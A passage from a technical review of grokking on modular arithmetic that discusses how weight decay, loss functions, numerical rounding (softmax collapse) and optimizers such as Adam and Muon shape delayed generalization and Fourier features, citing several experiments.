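The theorem covers two-class problems with an exponential loss and regression with squared error. In both cases it assumes a smooth network whose initial output is zero. Lyu and colleagues' modular addition experiment has 97 classes and ReLU neurons, so it tests the idea outside these conditions. Their network had 1,024 neurons and was trained with a learning rate of 0.002. With λ = 0.0001, it fitted the training pairs within a million steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance until about ten million steps.

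They then enlarged the starting weights by factors of up to 100. They set the output layer to zero at the start, because large starting weights normally produce large random outputs that destabilize training. Larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed generalization, as predicted, but the experiment does not establish that the delay grows with the logarithm of α.

Another of their experiments allows a rough check of the formula. They trained a model to fill in an ordinary 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1. The formula gives 2.3/(0.1 × 0.0001), or about 230,000 steps. The model fitted its training entries after about ten steps, and its test error fell sharply after about a million. The formula is too low by a factor of about four, which is reasonably close for a result that holds only as α goes to infinity.

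Lyu and colleagues also use homogeneity to argue against an earlier proposal by Liu and colleagues that networks generalize inside a narrow range of weight norms. Rescaling a homogeneous network does not change its predictions, so its norm alone cannot determine which sums it gets right. Lyu and colleagues argue that the norm matters because it determines how far the features must change during training to fit the data.

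### Memorizing, pruning and shrinking

Large starting weights make the two phases easy to separate. With ordinary starting weights they overlap, as a run in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows. The experimenters trained 512 ReLU neurons on 75% of the pairs mod 23 with a weight decay of 2.0. Besides accuracy and the norm, they tracked how concentrated each neuron's frequencies were, using a measure that equals 1 for a single frequency and 1/K for K equally strong ones. They distinguish three stages:

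1. Memorization. The norm rises quickly as the network fits its training pairs. All the frequencies in a neuron grow, at different speeds, so the neuron ends up with a mixture.
2. Growth with pruning, until about step 10,000. The norm is still rising. The strongest frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and test loss drops sharply.
3. Slow shrinkage. Weight decay now outweighs the gradient of the training loss, and test accuracy gradually approaches 100%.

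The network first learns the training pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) is also in the training set. Meanwhile, accuracy on the other training pairs falls to zero, and test accuracy falls from an initial 5% to zero. The two fall together because the network applies the same weights to a and b, so it always gives a pair and its mirror image the same answer. When 75% of the table is used for training, about 72% of the test pairs are mirror images of training pairs. The network gets these right once it has memorized the rest of the training set, but it fails on the remaining test pairs until the next stage.

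The pruning agrees with the small-weight equations, where the threshold for surviving weight decay rises as the network fits its training pairs. But test loss here falls most steeply while the norm is still rising, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that a network first memorizes and then generalizes because its norm falls. Movement along a zero-loss manifold describes only the last stage well, because the network is still reducing its training loss until then. The paper infers the roles of the loss and weight decay from the norm curve. Changing the weight decay partway through a run would provide stronger evidence.

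### Better features at a nearly constant training loss

Training loss can stop falling before it gets close to zero. With cross-entropy, a network can classify every training pair correctly but with low confidence. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan studied networks in this state. They trained 20 one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on 80% of the pairs mod 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a range they had chosen before the runs began.

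During this stretch, every network classified all its training pairs correctly at every update. The training loss was about 1.5, compared with 3.43 for a uniform guess, and varied by less than 8% within each run. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

The training method makes this combination possible. Apart from weight decay, each update has a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving just as fast when the loss is flat. Weight decay on the output layer caps that layer's norm at 5, which limits how confident the network's predictions can become.

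To find out when the features became useful, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan repeatedly fitted a separate output layer, which they never put into the network, to the network's current activations on the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs by update 6,500 in every run, while the network needed between 9,631 and 11,665 updates. More than 3,000 updates of the delay came after the features were good enough for 90% accuracy, while the network's own output layer was still learning to use them.

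The training loss of a one-layer transformer can rise while the network generalizes. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained ten of these networks on 20% of the pairs mod 113 and multiplied all the logits by a single number that shrank slowly from 2 toward 1. As accuracy on unseen pairs rose, the training loss increased by a median of 33%, though the networks still got every training pair right at every check. When the multiplier was held constant, the loss fell as accuracy rose. The direction of the training loss in this period therefore depends on the scale of the outputs, which makes it a poor guide to whether the network is still learning.

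Their theorem for constructed starting weights shows one way weight decay can improve the answers without affecting the fit. Some neurons in the construction are active only on unseen pairs, where they push the network toward wrong answers. The training loss gives these neurons no gradient, so weight decay shrinks them until the neurons that compute the sum outweigh them. Meanwhile, the training loss stays within about 0.02 of ln p. The construction is far from a practical network, since it needs more than 500,000 neurons at p = 101.

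The experiments also have limits. Networks with three to five hidden layers met a similar criterion in nearly every run at p = 31, but only after a search for suitable settings. Networks with one hidden layer and p of 47 or more still got some training pairs wrong during the period in question. Runs that normalized the updates differently still generalized, but their training loss kept falling as they did.

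### Predicting the delay from the norm

If weight decay drives the network from a large-norm solution to a small-norm one, the delay should depend on how far the norm has to fall. Decoupled weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. Without any gradient, the norm would therefore fall from N₁ to N₂ in about

ln(N₁/N₂)/(ηλ)

steps. Truong and colleagues propose that the delay between memorizing and generalizing follows this formula up to a constant factor, with N₁ the norm after memorizing and N₂ the norm after generalizing.

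They tested it on one-layer transformers that trained on half the table, with AdamW, η = 0.001 and λ = 1. At p = 97, ten runs memorized after about 800 steps and generalized after 1,840 on average. They then varied p. The fourth column below gives the time that weight decay alone would need to shrink the norm by the measured amount:

| p | Squared norm after memorizing | Squared norm after generalizing | Steps from decay alone | Measured delay |
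|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,680 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,320 | 950 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,010 | 585 |

The formula gives the right order of magnitude and correctly predicts a shorter delay at larger p. But from p = 53 to p = 127, the predicted delay falls by 40%, while the measured delay falls by 72%. The formula does worse when the task changes. The delay for multiplication mod 97 was about 3.5 times as long as for addition, but the logarithm of the norm ratio was only about 1.2 times as large.

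Truong and colleagues also report that the squared norm shrank at a rate of 0.0014 per step. Weight decay alone would shrink it at a rate of 0.002, because it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ = 0.999 at each step, so the gradient steps slowed the contraction. Truong and colleagues take the measured rate as a sign that AdamW speeds up the contraction, but they compare it with ηλ = 0.001, which is the rate for the norm and not for its square.

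Reducing the weight decay λ from 1 to 0.1 had roughly the expected effect, raising the time to generalize from 2,100 to 12,700 steps. This is a factor of six instead of the expected ten, and Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the norms. At λ = 0.01 no network generalized within 15,000 steps, but the runs were too short to be informative because 1/(ηλ) is then 100,000 steps. At λ = 2 only three of ten networks generalized, and at λ = 5 none did.

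The learning rate had a much larger effect than the formula allows. Reducing it by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, increased the time to generalize by a factor of 119, from 840 to about 100,000 steps.

Even where the formula works, it is weak evidence that the falling norm causes generalization. If the norm falls exponentially at a known rate, the time between any two moments is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the norms at those moments. The same relation would hold for anything that happened while the norm was falling, whether or not the norm influenced it.

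The quantity 1/(ηλ) is still a useful unit of time for comparing experiments. It is 5 million steps in the p = 97 run of Lyu and colleagues and 1,000 steps in these transformers, and both generalized after about two units. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues also had a unit of 1,000 steps but needed about ten units, probably partly because it trained on 30% of the table instead of half.

### Holding the norm fixed

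Controlling the norm helps test whether it causes the transition, which observation alone cannot settle. In a second study, Truong and colleagues first trained networks on addition mod 59 with λ = 1, letting the norm change freely. The networks had a trained embedding, one hidden layer and no layer normalization. They generalized when their norm had fallen to about 55, and this value varied by only 1 to 2% as the share of the table used for training went from 30% to 65%. This consistency suggests that the norm has to fall to a threshold before the networks generalize.

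As mentioned earlier, however, the networks also generalize when rescaling after every step clamps their norm at a fixed value. The table gives the median time to generalize at different multiples of the usual norm, both for these networks and for a one-layer attention model without layer normalization:

| Norm, relative to the usual value | Steps, hidden-layer network | Steps, attention model |
|---|---|---|
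| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

Over this range, the time grows exponentially with the norm. Increasing the norm by 10% roughly doubles the time in the hidden-layer network and more than quadruples it in the attention model. At 1.30 times the usual norm, the hidden-layer network took about 28,000 steps, somewhat fewer than exponential growth would predict. None of these runs generalized before step 20,000, so stopping there would have made a large norm appear to prevent generalization.

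Networks held at their usual norm generalized about as fast as unconstrained ones, so the rescaling itself was not responsible. Rescaling the weights only once changed the time to generalize by no more than about 15%, because training soon restored the norm. A larger norm also makes each update smaller relative to the weights, but this effect is too weak to explain the results. As the norm increases from 0.85 to 1.30, the relative size of an update falls by a third, while the time to generalize grows 19-fold. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened that time only 1.7- to 3.2-fold.

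A more likely reason is that a memorizing network with a larger norm has larger logits, so its training loss is already lower and it gains less by rearranging its weights. The study does not test this explanation, and Adam's rescaling of the gradients complicates it.

The modular addition results only partly carry over to sparse parity. Weight decay again largely determined the norm at which the networks generalized, and changing the learning rate fourfold shifted that norm by only about 3%. But the norm also depended on the amount of training data, which it did not in modular addition. Clamping the norm at a high value delayed generalization no more than weaker weight decay did at the same norm.

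Truong and colleagues contrast this with modular addition, where they say no weight decay setting reaches the slow, high-norm states. But they made that comparison only for λ between 1 and 8, and elsewhere they report that networks with λ = 0.3 generalized at a norm of 63, the same norm as the clamp at 1.15. The contrast between the two tasks may therefore be smaller than they suggest. Their norm-separation study found no delay on sparse parity, so whether that task shows grokking also depends on the setup.

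Layer normalization also weakens the effect. With it, holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value changed the time to generalize by at most a factor of about two, because the network rescales its activations.

Weight decay has almost no effect under the clamp, because it multiplies all the weight matrices by the same factor and the rescaling immediately undoes this. The training loss still favors efficient weights, because it is lower when margins are larger at the same norm. This may also help explain why some networks generalize without weight decay.

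In these networks, the size of the weight norm determines how fast the transition happens, and the transition favors solutions that fit the data with a smaller norm. The exception is a network that starts with large weights, which remains a kernel predictor until those weights have shrunk, so the fall in the norm is part of what causes the transition.

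## What happens to the Fourier structure when weight decay is removed?

Experiments without weight decay have given very different results. Nanda and colleagues' transformers, trained with cross-entropy on 30% of the pairs, never generalized without weight decay or some other regularization. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports a two-layer network that generalized without weight decay when trained on 80% of the pairs. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with only 12,000 parameters, trained on 80% of the pairs mod 10, generalized in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with a weight decay of 0.1 and in none with 1.0.

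The loss function, the amount of data and numerical precision explain much of this disagreement. Label noise matters too, since the network in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that got no test pair right without weight decay was trained with 10% random labels. The experiments below use only correct training labels.

### Periodic weights from squared error

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained two-layer networks with quadratic activations and no regularization, and the weights ended up close to cosine waves. Training used plain full-batch gradient descent with a squared-error loss on 49% of the pairs of numbers mod 97. The networks fitted their training pairs before any periodic structure appeared. Test loss peaked just before test accuracy jumped, and the weight norms began to grow at about the same time.

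Gromov also gave a formula for weights that solve the task. Neuron k has

u(a) = cos(2πka/p + φ_u), v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + φ_v), w(c) = cos(2πkc/p + φ_w),

where φ_u and φ_v are random and φ_w = φ_u + φ_v. This is the same phase alignment that the maximum-margin theorem later required.

The formula works because (u(a) + v(b))²·w(c) expands into a sum of waves, and phase alignment removes the random phases from one of them, ½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Across N neurons, these aligned waves add up to about N/2 at the correct answer. The other waves keep random phases and mostly cancel, leaving an error of about √N on each logit. The correct logit is therefore about five times the typical error with 100 neurons and ten times with 400.

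The maximum-margin construction uses eight neurons per frequency to cancel the unwanted waves exactly. Gromov's formula relies on random cancellation, so it becomes exact only in the wide-network limit, where its normalized L2,3 margin comes close to the theorem's maximum.

Researchers disagree about how closely trained networks match the formula. Gromov measured φ_u + φ_v − φ_w in trained networks and found values strongly clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with gradient descent. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula does, because training can adjust the phases to cancel the unwanted waves better. But in a network trained with AdamW, the frequencies stayed less concentrated than in the formula, although more data and longer training narrowed the gap.

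*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) reports networks that generalized even though some of their neurons had non-periodic weights, "in apparent contradiction" to Gromov. The results conflict less than this suggests, because a network can generalize with some irregular neurons if the periodic ones outweigh them, and Gromov's own measurements show leftover noise. With weight decay added, some output weights in the 2024 study fell below 10⁻⁴¹ long after the network had generalized, and test accuracy did not change, so weight decay was apparently removing unnecessary connections.

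Squared error limits the size of the logits because the target for the correct answer is a fixed number, and logits that overshoot it raise the loss. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason why shallow networks trained on squared error can generalize without weight decay. Networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings, so a limit on the logits is not always enough. Gromov's shallow networks generalized sooner and from fewer pairs with regularization.

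### Cross-entropy and very long training

Larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss, however large they already are. Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment without weight decay, training a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the pairs mod 97. They used full-batch gradient descent, with a learning rate inversely proportional to the loss so that training would not stall as the gradient vanished.

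Without weight decay, the network still generalized, but extremely gradually. Test accuracy rose from near zero to 100% as the training time t, measured as the sum of the learning rates, grew from about 10^100 to 10^10,000. In the run with weight decay, the sharp transition came at about t = 20,000.

These times look less strange in terms of the norm, which grows only like √(ln t) in this network. Between t = 10^100 and 10^10,000, the norm grows only tenfold, while the raw margin, which is roughly ln t, grows a hundredfold, from about 230 to about 23,000.

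This run is consistent with the theory, which predicts that gradient descent without weight decay slowly drifts toward larger normalized margins. However, Lyu and colleagues report the run's accuracy but not the network's frequencies, so we can't tell from it whether the weights became sinusoidal.

Ordinary training code could not follow this path to the end, because the loss at t = 10^10,000 is roughly 10^−10,000, while the smallest positive number in double precision is about 5 × 10^−324. Rounding causes problems well before the loss reaches that limit.

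### How rounding stops learning

Prieto and colleagues studied this problem mainly in ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. They trained on 40% of the pairs mod 113 with cross-entropy, AdamW and no weight decay, and test accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. They explain the failure in three steps:

1. Once the network gets every training pair right, it can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up all its logits. In a homogeneous network, this only requires lengthening the weight vector without turning it. The updates soon point largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers.
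2. As the logits grow, rounding removes the wrong answers from the calculation. After division by the correct answer's exponential, the sum in the denominator of the softmax (the function that turns logits into probabilities) is 1 + e^(−m). Here m is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the wrong ones. For large m, the computer rounds this sum to exactly 1.
3. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1, so its loss and the gradient of its logit are exactly zero. The wrong logits still receive small gradients, but these are not enough for the network to keep learning the rule.

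Prieto and colleagues call the growth in step 1 "naïve loss minimization" and the rounding failure "softmax collapse". The threshold for m depends on the number format. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) put it at 5.5 for the 16-bit format bfloat16, 16.6 for single precision and 36.7 for double precision. By comparison, test accuracy in Lyu and colleagues' run began to rise only when the margin reached roughly 230.

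To test the explanation, Prieto and colleagues counted the collapsed training pairs at every epoch. With larger training sets, their networks started to generalize without weight decay, then stopped improving when the collapse began. The collapse began earlier in single precision than in double. With 40% of the pairs used for training, it began before test accuracy had improved at all, even in double precision. Smaller training sets are easier to fit, so the logits start growing sooner.

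Removing the gradient of the correct logits from epoch 6,000 on stopped a network that would otherwise have generalized from improving, in much the same way. Collapse also stopped learning under stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate that grew as the gradient shrank, so Adam's rescaling was not the cause. With a constant learning rate, gradient descent has another rounding problem, because many updates become too small to change the weights.

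These results offer an explanation for the failures of Nanda and colleagues' transformers without weight decay. According to Barron and colleagues, that study calculated the loss in double precision, but double precision only raises the threshold.

### Changing the softmax or the update

If rounding is what stops learning, preventing it should let networks generalize without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues first replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

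s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0.

This alternative to softmax is called StableMax. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 20 and the only wrong answer has a logit of 0. Softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is lost to rounding when the exponentials are added in single precision. StableMax turns the logits into 21 and 1, so the wrong answer gets 1/22, or about 4.5%, and the gradient doesn't vanish.

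With StableMax and no weight decay, the network with two hidden layers generalized from the same 40% of the pairs mod 113 while its weight norm rose substantially. Prieto and colleagues found a few strong frequencies in the Fourier transform of the output weights, much like those in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. They call these results "very superficial" and do not compare the strengths of the frequencies with those in a matching network trained with weight decay. But the experiment shows that sparse frequencies can form in a network trained with a classification loss while its norm is rising.

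The result with StableMax is weaker evidence for margin maximization, because the loss falls like a power of the logits and lacks the exponential tail that the theorems about gradient descent and the L2 margin rely on.

Their other remedy, ⊥Grad, leaves the softmax unchanged and removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. If g is the gradient, the update is

θ ← θ − η·(g − (θ·g/θ·θ)·θ).

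For weights θ = (3, 4) and gradient g = (1, 2), the part of the gradient along θ is 0.44 × (3, 4) = (1.32, 1.76). The optimizer uses only the remainder, (−0.32, 0.24), which is perpendicular to θ. Updates can therefore turn the weights but not move them along their current direction. With small steps the norm barely changes, which is similar to the experiments in which Truong and colleagues held it fixed.

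A transformer trained on subtraction mod 113 with this method reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a memorization phase. On addition, a network with two hidden layers generalized sooner with ⊥Grad than with any weight decay value Prieto and colleagues tried. They conclude that weight decay mainly serves to prevent the rescaling and the resulting rounding errors. In their view, weight decay delays generalization because the network keeps scaling up its logits until the growing penalty outweighs the falling loss.

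The input encoding can also make weight decay unnecessary. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-hot inputs with random binary vectors of length 14, the pairs became harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy rose together without regularization.

### Correcting the rounding alone

StableMax prevents the rounding error but also changes the loss function. Barron and colleagues kept ordinary cross-entropy and changed only how the computer evaluates it. Their code computes the gradient with respect to the correct logit as −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), instead of subtracting 1 from a probability that may already have rounded to 1. The numerator stays nonzero even when the denominator rounds to 1.

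They tested this without weight decay on a² + b² mod 97, using two-layer networks, Adam and single precision. Gromov's formula also solves this task, with a² and b² in place of a and b. The ordinary and corrected losses gave similar results until test accuracy reached 61%. Around step 1,250, m reached 16.6. With the ordinary loss, the training loss then spiked and test accuracy fell to 23%. Test accuracy continued to rise with the corrected loss, reaching 85%.

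The spike comes from the way Adam rescales gradients. Once all the pairs in a batch have collapsed, the gradients nearly vanish, and so does Adam's running average of their squares. If a few pairs then fall back below the threshold, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by a very small number, which can produce a step large enough to damage what the network has learned. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) also traces such spikes to rounding and finds that computing only the loss in double precision removes them.

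Spikes are not always harmful. Barron and colleagues argue that in networks with layer normalization before the output and no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights without changing the logits. This makes later updates smaller relative to the weights, like an accidental cut in the learning rate. Prieto and colleagues suggest that spikes can also help networks generalize by moving them away from full collapse.

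Rounding may not explain the whole effect of weight decay. On a² + b², training with the corrected loss reached 100% test accuracy with a weight decay of 0.2 and 85% without it. The two runs also used different values of ε, the small constant that Adam adds to its denominators, so the gap may not come from weight decay alone. In separate runs on addition mod 31, m leveled off near ln(1/ε) with weight decay and kept growing without it. Barron and colleagues did not measure frequencies, so their results do not show whether the corrected loss also changes the learned waves.

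Generalization without weight decay may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that multilayer networks trained without weight decay eventually lost their test accuracy in very long runs, and that a small amount of weight decay prevented this. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition also generalized and later collapsed. The evidence for what went wrong inside these networks comes from the eigenvalues of their weight matrices, which do not show whether the Fourier structure broke down.

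### Activations on a sphere

The clearest Fourier structure without weight decay appears in networks that cannot use the length of their activations. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, a one-layer transformer rescales its internal vector to length one before and after each layer. Each answer's logit is ten times the cosine of the angle between the final vector and the answer's output vector.

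The logits therefore lie between −10 and 10. With 113 answers, m cannot exceed 20 − ln 112 ≈ 15.3, which is below the single-precision threshold of 16.6, so the network can't reach softmax collapse at any weight decay.

Training used cross-entropy and AdamW on 30% of the pairs mod 113. The comparison network had layer normalization and the usual weight decay of 1. All ten runs in each configuration generalized:

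| Network | Weight decay | Mean epochs, learning rate 0.0001 | Mean epochs, learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1 | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Sphere | 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Sphere | 0 | 2,480 | 820 |

On the sphere, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay made little difference at the lower learning rate and slowed generalization at the higher one.

For each of the five strongest frequencies w, the waves cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain up to 54% of the variance in the neurons' activity in the layer-normalization network. On the sphere, they explain at most 29% with weight decay, and less than 10% for several frequencies. Without weight decay, they explain up to 63%.

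Weight decay made the waves in the hidden activity less clean, but networks with weaker waves could still answer accurately. Networks that generalized kept more than 99% test accuracy when the experimenters removed all but the five strongest frequencies from the logits, so the logits still depended on a few frequencies.

The study attributes this damage to a conflict between weight decay and the rescaling. If the network rescales every vector to length one, shrinking the weights does not change the output, but it makes each update larger relative to the weights, and training becomes unstable. This explanation is exact only for the input and output vectors. The attention and neuron layers add their results to a vector of length one, so shrinking their weights also weakens their contribution to the sum. Either the instability or the weaker contribution could have damaged the waves.

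The experiment does not isolate the effect of removing weight decay from an ordinary transformer, because all the comparison networks used a weight decay of 1. Bounding the output did not remove the delay by itself, since a layer-normalization network with normalized output weights still memorized first. The sphere also does not replace regularization on every task. On permutations of five objects, none of the spherical networks generalized within 100,000 epochs, with or without weight decay, while most of the layer-normalization networks did.

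### Switching weight decay off after generalization

All these experiments without weight decay leave it out from the start. No published experiment appears to have trained a network with weight decay until it generalizes, then switched the weight decay off and tracked how the frequencies change.

The closest study to this question is Lin and Wang's *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026). They briefly raised or lowered AdamW's weight decay after a network had fitted its training set but before it generalized, then restored the original value. They did this at thousands of points in training, on modular addition and two parity tasks. Early changes shifted the time of generalization unpredictably. Later, a larger temporary increase made the network generalize sooner, and a larger decrease made it generalize later.

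The later changes had little effect on which solution the network reached. Lin and Wang compared each altered network with the unaltered one when both had reached the same test accuracy. For late changes, test loss hardly rose along the straight line between the two sets of weights. In modular addition, this was also true of changes made well before the effect on timing became regular. Temporarily weakening weight decay at this stage therefore mainly delays generalization.

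This suggests, but does not show, that a network would keep its waves if weight decay were removed after it had generalized. The training loss already favors them, and frequencies that weight decay has reduced almost to zero would have little to grow back from. But the logits would start growing again, and in single precision a loss spike could damage the waves. A good test would therefore use the corrected cross-entropy, to rule out rounding as the cause of any change in the frequencies.

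### What can replace weight decay?

Limiting the scale of the logits is the easiest function of weight decay to replace. Squared error, ⊥Grad and the spherical constraint each do this in a different way. StableMax and the corrected cross-entropy let the logits grow but prevent that growth from stopping the gradient. The scale of activations inside the network also matters. Singh and colleagues found that transformers generalized fastest with layer normalization on the input to the neuron layer. At each step of training an ordinary transformer, they also measured how removing that input's scale affected the training loss. The loss rose sharply while the network was memorizing and less as it generalized, which suggests that memorization relied on scale.

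Without weight decay, other mechanisms can only partly prune the frequencies. When the weights are small, the strongest frequency in a neuron can still outgrow the others, which fits the periodic weights that Gromov found. However, the weaker frequencies may remain, whereas they disappeared with weight decay in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. None of the studies above measures how concentrated the frequencies are in otherwise identical ordinary networks with and without weight decay, so the size of this effect is unknown.

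With correct labels, a network can generalize without removing its memorized weights, as long as the waves outweigh them on unseen pairs. This can happen while the total norm rises, as it did in the StableMax runs and in the transformers that Singh and colleagues trained using another network's probabilities. With random labels, keeping what the network has memorized lowers the training loss. None of the remedies for rounding changes that, so they are unlikely to replace weight decay when some of the labels are wrong.

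## What changes when the penalty or the optimizer is different?

Most of the experiments so far used gradient descent or a version of Adam, with an L2 penalty, decoupled decay or no penalty. Other optimizers measure step size differently, which changes the margin they favor. Other penalties change which solutions are penalized least.

### Each optimizer has its own margin

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given L2 length. If we measure the step with another norm, the best direction changes too. Suppose the gradient of a 2 × 2 weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Up to size and an overall minus sign, the best steps are:

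| Norm of the step | Rows of the best step | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | Gradient descent |
| Largest weight | (1, 1), (1, 1) | Adam, approximately |
| Spectral | (1, 0), (0, 1) | Muon |

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This gradient stretches vectors along (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and vectors along (1, −1) by a factor of 1, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Muon keeps the two directions but sets both singular values to 1, which is called orthogonalization.

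Gronich and Vardi prove that each optimizer favors a large margin measured in its own norm. For Adam, that norm is the size of the largest weight, and for Muon it is the largest spectral norm of any layer. They assume a smooth homogeneous network, two classes, a decaying learning rate, and weights that converge in direction to a limit with a positive margin. As with gradient descent, the proof guarantees only a KKT point. In their experiments with two-layer networks trained to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, each type of optimizer reached the largest margin in its own norm.

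These results establish which margin an optimizer favors, but not which network has the largest such margin on modular addition, so none of them derives Fourier features. The theorem that does identify the largest-margin network uses the L2,3 norm.

For squaring neurons, a short calculation suggests that cosines are not the best weights under the largest-weight norm. Whatever the norm, the average class-weighted margin depends on the product u(a)·v(b)·w(a + b). This product averages 1/4 for phase-aligned cosines of height 1 and, when p is large, 1/2 for square waves that jump between 1 and −1. If a wide network uses all frequencies and spreads the phases evenly, the wrong answers tie in both cases, so the square waves give about twice the margin. Adam may therefore favor periodic weights that aren't cosines, though the calculation doesn't show that training reaches them.

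### When Muon behaves like gradient descent

Orthogonalizing a large matrix exactly is expensive, so practical versions of Muon approximate it. They divide the gradient by its L2 norm plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, and then apply a polynomial to the singular values five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that on linearly separable two-class problems, this version favors the same margin as gradient descent. (The Frobenius norm in the title is the L2 norm of a matrix's entries.)

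This happens because the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than ε. Suppose its singular values are 2 × 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹². Dividing by about 10⁻⁷ gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵. The standard polynomial effectively multiplies such small inputs by 3.4445, so five applications multiply both values by about 485. Exact orthogonalization would make the two values equal, but here their ratio is still 2 to 1, so the update is a rescaled gradient descent step.

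Removing ε does not reliably make Muon maximize the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues construct examples with a fixed number of polynomial steps in which the final direction maximizes neither margin. Muon can maximize the spectral margin if the number of polynomial steps grows logarithmically during training, but with the standard polynomial, ε must also vary with the gradient.

Adam has a similar constant in its denominators. Gronich and Vardi leave it out because an earlier analysis that kept it found a preference for the L2 margin. In both cases, the preference in the limit of infinite training depends on a constant that hardly matters while gradients are large. A run that ends soon after the network generalizes may be too short for the constant to matter.

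With decoupled weight decay, the optimizer also determines which norm of the weights is limited. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) show in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with decoupled decay λ minimizes the loss subject to a limit of 1/λ on each matrix's spectral norm. Before the learning rate is applied, each step adds a matrix of spectral norm 1 and subtracts λ times the weights, so the two terms can cancel only if the weights' spectral norm is at most 1/λ. A similar result for AdamW limits each weight's magnitude to 1/λ, which is 1 at the decay strength Nanda and colleagues used.

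### The same algorithm in 154 or 254 neurons

Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, tested how the training method affects a network that performs modular addition. Their main network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and was trained on 60% of the pairs mod 31. The reference version used Adam with coupled weight decay of 0.001. It fit its training pairs by about epoch 100 and generalized more than a thousand epochs later.

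To estimate how many neurons carry the computation, they measured the L2 norm of each first-layer neuron's outgoing weights. If the norms of n neurons are a₁, …, aₙ, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σ aⱼ)² / (n·Σ aⱼ²),

and n·PR is the effective number of neurons. Four neurons with norms 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 4²/4 = 4 effective neurons. With norms 1, 1, 0 and 0 the number is 2, and with 3, 1, 0 and 0 it is 16/10 = 1.6.

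The reference network had about 154 effective neurons out of 256. About 84 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing norms below a tenth of the average. This concentration developed during the delay, as the participation ratio fell from at least 0.997 when the network had fitted its training pairs to between 0.59 and 0.67 when it generalized.

Sager and colleagues then made a single change, rescaling the gradient of each first-layer neuron's incoming weights at every step so that all these gradients had the same size but kept their directions. The effective number rose to about 254, and mean test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

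The circuit-efficiency account does not clearly favor either network. In a matched comparison, the equalized network had a slightly larger L2 norm than the reference (26.7 versus 26.1) and a slightly larger average margin (5.15 versus 5.02). The maximum-margin theorem also does not determine the number of neurons, because the same L2,3 norm can be spread across any number above the theorem's minimum.

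Outgoing norms can be misleading in a ReLU network, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. Sager and colleagues therefore also removed neurons one at a time and measured the change in the correct logit. The participation ratio of these changes rose from 0.42 to 0.80, so equalization spread the computation across more neurons, though less evenly than the outgoing norms suggest.

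### How similar are the two solutions?

Both networks used the Fourier algorithm, not the pizza algorithm. Sager and colleagues fitted cosines of a + b − c to the logits on the training pairs alone, and the fitted function gave the correct output for every held-out pair.

However, the cosines explained only 57% of the variance in the reference network's logits and 42% in the equalized network's. The unexplained part differed widely between random starts, so it is more likely noise than a second algorithm. The agreement therefore applies to the part of the logits that determines the answer.

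The networks differed in how many frequencies they needed. The experimenters kept only the strongest frequencies in the first layer's weights and measured test accuracy:

| Frequencies kept, out of 15 | Reference | Equalized |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 42% |
| 6 | 86% | 69% |
| 8 | 97% | 86% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% |

The equalized network depended on more frequencies, but its individual neurons concentrated more on a single frequency. On average, a neuron's strongest frequency held 88% of its Fourier power, compared with 67% in the reference network. The reference network's nearly unused neurons may lower its figure, because the average counts them the same as the others.

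### The gradient relative to weight decay

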